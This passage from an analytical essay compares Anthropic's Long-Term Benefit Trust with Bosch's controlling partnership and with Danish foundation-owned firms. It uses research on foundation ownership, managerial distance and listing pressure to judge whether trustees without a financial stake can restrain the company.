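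The foundation's stake gave it a financial reason to act. The Norwegian fund's stake was worth $5.54 billion at the end of June 2025, which implies that the foundation's was worth about $87 billion. The foundation could see from the falling share price that something was wrong, and waiting was expensive. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, and the failures they are meant to prevent might not lower Anthropic's share price until it was too late. A large shareholding would make them quick to react to lost sales, but it could also make them reluctant to delay a profitable model, so it would not necessarily make them better at this job.

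Finally, the foundation did not have to fight the management. It already had a new chief executive it supported, and it disagreed only with the directors above him. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the founders who control the general vote. Trustees who challenged the board over a decision he favored could end up opposing him, his co-founders and many of the staff. They have the legal power to do so, but they have less inside knowledge than the foundation had and, judging by their record so far, no successors ready.

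## Whether control without a financial stake works

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had tens of billions of dollars at stake when it replaced the drugmaker's board in 2025. The Trust and the Industrietreuhand have almost no money at stake, and economists would normally expect such vote-holders to do a poor job.

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, have studied many companies that seem to contradict this expectation. Most are in Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies. The foundations' directors get a fixed fee, rarely own shares in the company and usually choose their own successors. But the foundations themselves own shares, often all of them, so their record is limited evidence about Bosch and Anthropic.

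### Survival, debt and managers

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studied 394 foundation-controlled Danish companies from 2003 to 2012, alongside about 50,000 other limited companies.

| | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving more than 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Of companies that reached age 30, share gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
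| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Managers leaving per company each year | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The first row makes foundation ownership look better than it is. Founders usually hand over a company about 30 years after starting it, so businesses that fail young never become foundation-owned. Comparing companies between ages 30 and 60 is fairer, but some bias remains because founders rarely leave a failing business to a foundation. Foundation-owned companies' advantage over family-owned ones in avoiding closure or takeover was not statistically significant.

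The evidence for a difference in equity is stronger. A company with more equity and less debt can survive more bad years. After adjusting for size, industry and profits, the gap was 11 percentage points between foundation-owned companies and all others, and 6 points between foundation-owned and family companies.

Foundation-owned companies seem to lose more managers than other companies, but they also employ more. With this and other differences taken into account, they had about 0.07 fewer departures a year than the rest. That difference disappeared after a year in which the company lost money. Foundation-owned companies then lost more managers than family companies, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss their own members. The data do not distinguish dismissals from resignations, but they give little support to the fear that owners without a personal stake will tolerate failure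 indefinitely.

### Profits and growth

Thomsen (2018) reviewed the evidence country by country in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* and concluded that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others. In earlier work on the 300 largest nonfinancial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992, he found no significant difference in returns between the two groups. In a later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, the large ones earned more on their assets than other large companies did, while the small ones earned less than other small companies.

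They also grew more slowly, with sales rising by an average of 4.8 percent a year, compared with 6.7 percent at other companies. Over twelve years, those rates would increase sales by about 76 percent and 118 percent respectively. Foundations avoid issuing shares that would weaken their control and dislike borrowing to pay for acquisitions, so they probably choose to forgo some growth.

German results are less favorable. Thomsen cites work by Draheim and Franke finding that foundation-owned companies earned significantly lower returns on equity than companies of similar size in the same industries. Lower debt may be part of the reason, because it reduces return on equity even when the underlying business is equally profitable. A later paper, *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017), found that these companies also use more labor than comparable ones.

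The best recent international evidence is more positive. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compares listed companies controlled by foundations with other listed companies matched by size and industry. Its main sample covers 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies earned an average return on assets of 12.1 percent, against 10 percent for the others, and investors valued them at 1.63 times the book value of their assets, compared with 1.32. After adjustment for debt, age and other differences, the foundation-owned companies' returns were still 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher.

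Founders may choose foundations for companies that are already good. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could predict a company's profits that far ahead. This answers the objection only in part, because their sample excludes any business that did badly and passed to another owner before 2001. The long average tenure therefore partly reflects which companies lasted.

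Kuhn and Thomsen addressed the problem more directly in a study described in the 2018 review. They followed companies that switched to foundation ownership, compared them with similar companies that did not, and found that the switch had no significant effect on performance. This suggests that a good company can come under a controller with no personal profit motive without getting worse, but not that the change will make it better.

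Research on goals other than profit is closer to the Trust's purpose. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social measures than similar companies and kept up this work during the financial crisis. Thomsen's *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (2026) describes a new study which found that, after a Danish parental leave reform, leave rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more at foundation-owned companies than at comparable family companies. These results suggest that foundation owners can protect people other than shareholders, although pollution and parental leave are much easier to measure than the risk of an AI disaster.

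Foundations have paid for much of this research. The 2018 study of Danish companies omitted some of its funding, and *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added grants from nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Schröder and Thomsen also list foundation grants, and Thomsen wrote his 2026 review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. The researchers disclose unwelcome results, such as slower growth, so there is no particular reason to distrust their numbers. But Thomsen wrote or co-wrote a large part of the research on foundation ownership, which he estimates amounts to less than 1 percent of the research on other kinds of owners.

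### Managerial distance

If these owners have no financial incentive, something else must explain why many of them do well. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen proposed an explanation based on "managerial distance", the degree to which a foundation's board is separate from the company it controls. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and meet in the same building, so they supervise themselves. At the other, the foundation's directors see the company from outside, much as an investor would. Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners".

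*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) turned this idea into an index and tested it on data from 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. A foundation gets one point for each of six features, but two are mutually exclusive, so the maximum is five. The table applies the same features to the two vote-holders, neither of which was in the sample.

| Feature that earns a point | The Industrietreuhand | The Trust |
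|---|---|---|
| No more than two of its members sit on the company's board | No, about six partners do | Yes, no trustee does |
| Other owners hold shares that do not trade publicly | Yes | No |
| Other owners hold shares that trade publicly | No | Yes |
| It controls more than one company | No | No |
| Its office is at a different address | Unclear | Unclear |
| It has a general charitable purpose | Apparently not | Arguably |

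Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5 percent. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for those that shared more.

Returns were highest, however, when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. On a typical foundation board of six, that means one person, or at most two. Foundations with no shared directors did worse than average. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed without letting the company's managers take it over.

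Success might also lead to a high score, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate office. The study checked this by calculating the index for 84 of the companies as of 1998. The 1998 index predicted profits in 2003–2008, whereas 1998 profits did not predict later profits or a higher score. But the effect was far from significant when the analysis included only changes within each company over time. The index hardly changed during those years, so this test had little variation to analyze. The finding therefore depends on comparing different companies, which may differ in other ways.

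Danish savings banks are a cautionary example. Of 17 savings associations that became stock companies under foundation control after 1988, only six survived to 2009. The law had required more than half of each foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Parliament dropped the rule in 2011, after several banks had failed and legislators had seen early results of Hansmann and Thomsen's research. Hansmann and Thomsen think it also matters a good deal that the banks lacked a famous founder whose life's work the directors might feel bound to protect.

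The Industrietreuhand gets at least one point on this index and the Trust at least two. Bosch's low score points to a real risk, since the Industrietreuhand's partners largely supervise themselves, although they do have a founder's will to follow. The Trust is above the best range because no trustee sits in on Anthropic's board meetings. Giving one trustee a board seat, or at least observer rights, would bring the Trust closer to the Danish foundations that did best.

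Even so, the index predicts profits. Distance helps a foundation's directors judge a business by its returns, but the Trust exists partly to question the pursuit of returns. A trustee may need more technical knowledge to recognize an unsafe model than a Danish foundation director needs to recognize poor financial results.

### How far the findings carry over

The Danish foundations usually had large shareholdings. Their directors could not keep the profits, but the foundations' wealth and grants depended on those profits. The Industrietreuhand and the Trust have no comparable interest. The main samples provide no test of control by a body with votes and almost no shares.

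A closer comparison is the foundations that many Dutch companies used to defend themselves against takeovers. The foundation held the votes of preferred shares while investors received the economic rights. According to Thomsen's 2018 review, managers controlled or at least influenced these foundations, and the arrangement removed checks on management. One such foundation had 63 percent of the votes at the retailer Royal Ahold, where an accounting scandal later broke out. Ahold is a single case, and its foundation existed to prevent takeovers, not to protect the public. But it illustrates the risk of giving votes to people who have no money at stake and too little independence from management.

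Letting board members choose their own successors seems to be less of a problem. Thomsen reports that Danish foundations with self-electing boards did no worse than those with members appointed by outsiders, and possibly better. In Italy, local authorities directly or indirectly chose most directors of the foundations that owned banks. Politicians came to dominate those boards, and the banks had more bad loans. Self-election is therefore not an obvious weakness of the Trust or the Industrietreuhand, at least for profits.

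Age is a bigger difference. When Bosch's executors completed their settlement in 1964, the company was 78 years old and had an established business. Anthropic was two years old when it set up the Trust. It had no long record of profits, and its industry was changing every few months. The Danish research provides very little evidence about companies like that, and the finding that small foundation-owned companies earned lower returns is not encouraging.

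Funding may be the biggest difference between the two models. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow. In 2026 Thomsen named limited access to equity as the model's main weakness. Bosch avoids this problem by retaining most of its earnings.

Anthropic's finances in October were stronger than its reputation for heavy spending suggests. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The listing and the private sale could bring its cash to about $250 billion. But Mowshowitz also put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Zinner's count of all long-term commitments was higher. The $250 billion would cover less than a third of the computing commitments, which equal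 about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter.

Anthropic can manage this if sales keep growing quickly. If they slow down, it will need lenders, suppliers or new stockholders, who can ask for conditions. Foundation-owned companies tend to get good terms. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes research on 411 listed companies between 2003 and 2021. Thomsen reports that those under foundation control had better credit ratings and cheaper loans with fewer conditions. Low debt and steady owners probably explain much of that, so Anthropic cannot count on the same treatment just because it has a Trust.

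Some of the research favors Anthropic's design. Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofit control is most useful when customers cannot judge the quality of what they buy, because a controller who cannot keep the profits has less reason to cheat them. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership was most strongly associated with performance in fields such as drugs and medical equipment, where quality is hard to judge. AI is similar, since a customer can tell whether Claude writes good code but not whether its training has made it dangerous. The protection is weaker at Anthropic than at a nonprofit, though, because the founders, many employees and the other stockholders benefit from its profits.

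### Bosch's record under pressure

The diesel scandal is the clearest mark against Bosch's system of control. Bosch had supplied engine control units, including software, to Volkswagen and other carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. In 2017 it agreed to pay American car owners and dealers $327.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. In May 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff. The penalty itself was €2 million, and the other €88 million took away Bosch's economic benefit.

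A controlling shareholder should catch failures of supervision. The prosecutors' case covered units that Bosch had delivered since 2008. Franz Fehrenbach ran the company from 2003 to 2012, then chaired its supervisory board while he was a general partner of the Industrietreuhand. He oversaw the response to a scandal that had partly developed while he was chief executive. Nothing suggests that he knew about the cheating, but an investigation of what had gone wrong would have had to examine his years in charge. Hansmann and Thomsen's index measures this kind of conflict.

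The Industrietreuhand has not said publicly what it did about the scandal. Its partners may have demanded better controls in private, or they may have left the matter to managers. Volkmar Denner, who succeeded Fehrenbach as head of management in 2012, stayed until the end of 2021, so the partners did not visibly use their power to change the leadership.

More recently, Bosch has struggled with weak demand for cars and the slow, expensive move to electric vehicles. Its operating profit in 2025 was about 2 percent of sales. That September it announced 13,000 job cuts in its car-parts business, mostly in Germany, on top of about 9,000 already planned. Together the cuts amount to about one in twenty jobs across the group.

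Here the Industrietreuhand's role is a little easier to trace. Some of its partners manage the company or sit on its supervisory board, so they took part in the restructuring even if the partnership itself never voted on it. The partnership also used its votes to set the higher dividend for 2025, a year in which thousands of employees learned that their jobs would be cut. The increase of €72 million is tiny compared with Bosch's sales and goes mostly to charity, but it must have been hard to explain to factory workers.

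Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs than others during the financial crisis, although the result was statistically weak. Such protection has limits, as Bosch's own job cuts show. But its competitors have also been cutting jobs, including Continental, which is publicly traded, and ZF, which belongs mostly to a municipal foundation. The industry's troubles therefore explain the cuts better than Bosch's ownership does. By the founder's own standard, the partners have done reasonably well, since Bosch remains independent and could agree to its largest acquisition ever in 2024 despite a poor year.

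### What the Trust is known to have done

The Trust's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. Anthropic has announced directors the trustees elected and new trustees they chose, but there is no documented case of the trustees changing a product release, a contract or a safety policy.

The trustees may have had influence that the public cannot see. They work through directors, whose meetings are private, and directors who know that the trustees can replace them may change their votes without being threatened. For example, under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for testing and securing powerful models, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. The public could not tell from the final document whether the trustees had rewritten half the draft or approved it without comment.

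The evidence of inaction is that the trustees were slow to fill seats on the board and on the Trust itself. These delays make it harder to believe that the trustees were working energetically behind the scenes, but they do not show what the trustees said about any particular model.

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and its core plan is to use AI to improve AI. American law requires a majority of directors to sign such a filing, so if the board still had three Trust-elected directors and three others, at least one Trust-elected director must have signed it. Directors can sign a cautious legal document without sharing its priorities, but the Trust's directors evidently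 did not prevent this account of the company from reaching investors.

The listing will make some of the Trust's actions easier to see. A listed American company must report within four business days when a director resigns or loses a seat, and must describe any disagreement that led a director to resign. If the trustees replaced a director over safety, the public would soon know that the director had left, and might learn why. Years without such a report would be fairly good evidence that the trustees had not used their main power, though they could still have influenced decisions through advice.

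### Whether the Trust will hold under market pressure

Shortly before the listing, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, discussed Anthropic's structure in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. They considered what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In 2023, after investors and staff helped to reverse the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Tallarita had argued that even creative governance structures would struggle to tame the profit motive.

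Hwang and Lund, cited by Schröder and Thomsen, are more hopeful. They argue that a foundation's lasting commitment to a company can be an advantage in itself, because employees, customers and lenders can rely on promises that an ordinary owner might break after selling out. On this view, the Trust could make Anthropic more valuable by making its safety promises believable. But the argument is weaker for the Trust because it can give up control much more easily than a Danish foundation can.

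Research on listed companies gives mixed support to both sides. Schröder and Thomsen compared listed foundation-owned companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies earned a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower and invested much less. Schröder and Thomsen suspect that outside shareholders pushed them toward short-term earnings, even though a foundation controlled the votes. If that is right, a secure vote-holder does not fully protect a company from stock-market pressure.

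In an earlier study of Danish and Swedish companies from 2003 to 2009, Hansmann and Thomsen found the opposite. Listed foundation-owned companies outperformed comparable listed companies, while unlisted ones did worse. They think a share price can help a foundation's directors by giving them a public measure of performance that managers cannot explain away. That measure could mislead Anthropic's trustees, because the price may rise when the company releases a risky model early and fall when it waits.

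A falling share price would cost the trustees nothing, but it would affect nearly everyone around them. Employees with stock might leave or be less willing to support the trustees' choice for the designated seat. New investors would demand more shares for the same money. Executives would face questions every quarter about products they had held back. The Irish Times expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars. Investors may be less patient if they have to wait for safety tests as well as profits.

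Impatient stockholders have little formal power as long as the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, but they can sell, which matters to a company that may need to raise more money. If the founders agreed with a costly safety decision, they could use their votes to protect it and shield the trustees from market pressure. If the founders sided with impatient investors, the trustees would have to rely on four directors, one of whom they might not be able to replace.

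So far, investors do not seem worried about the Trust. The prospectus described its powers, and they still paid more than Anthropic had first asked. Some may have bought because they think the trustees protect a valuable reputation, and others because they expect the trustees never to interfere. The market's reaction to the first long delay of a profitable model would show which group is larger.
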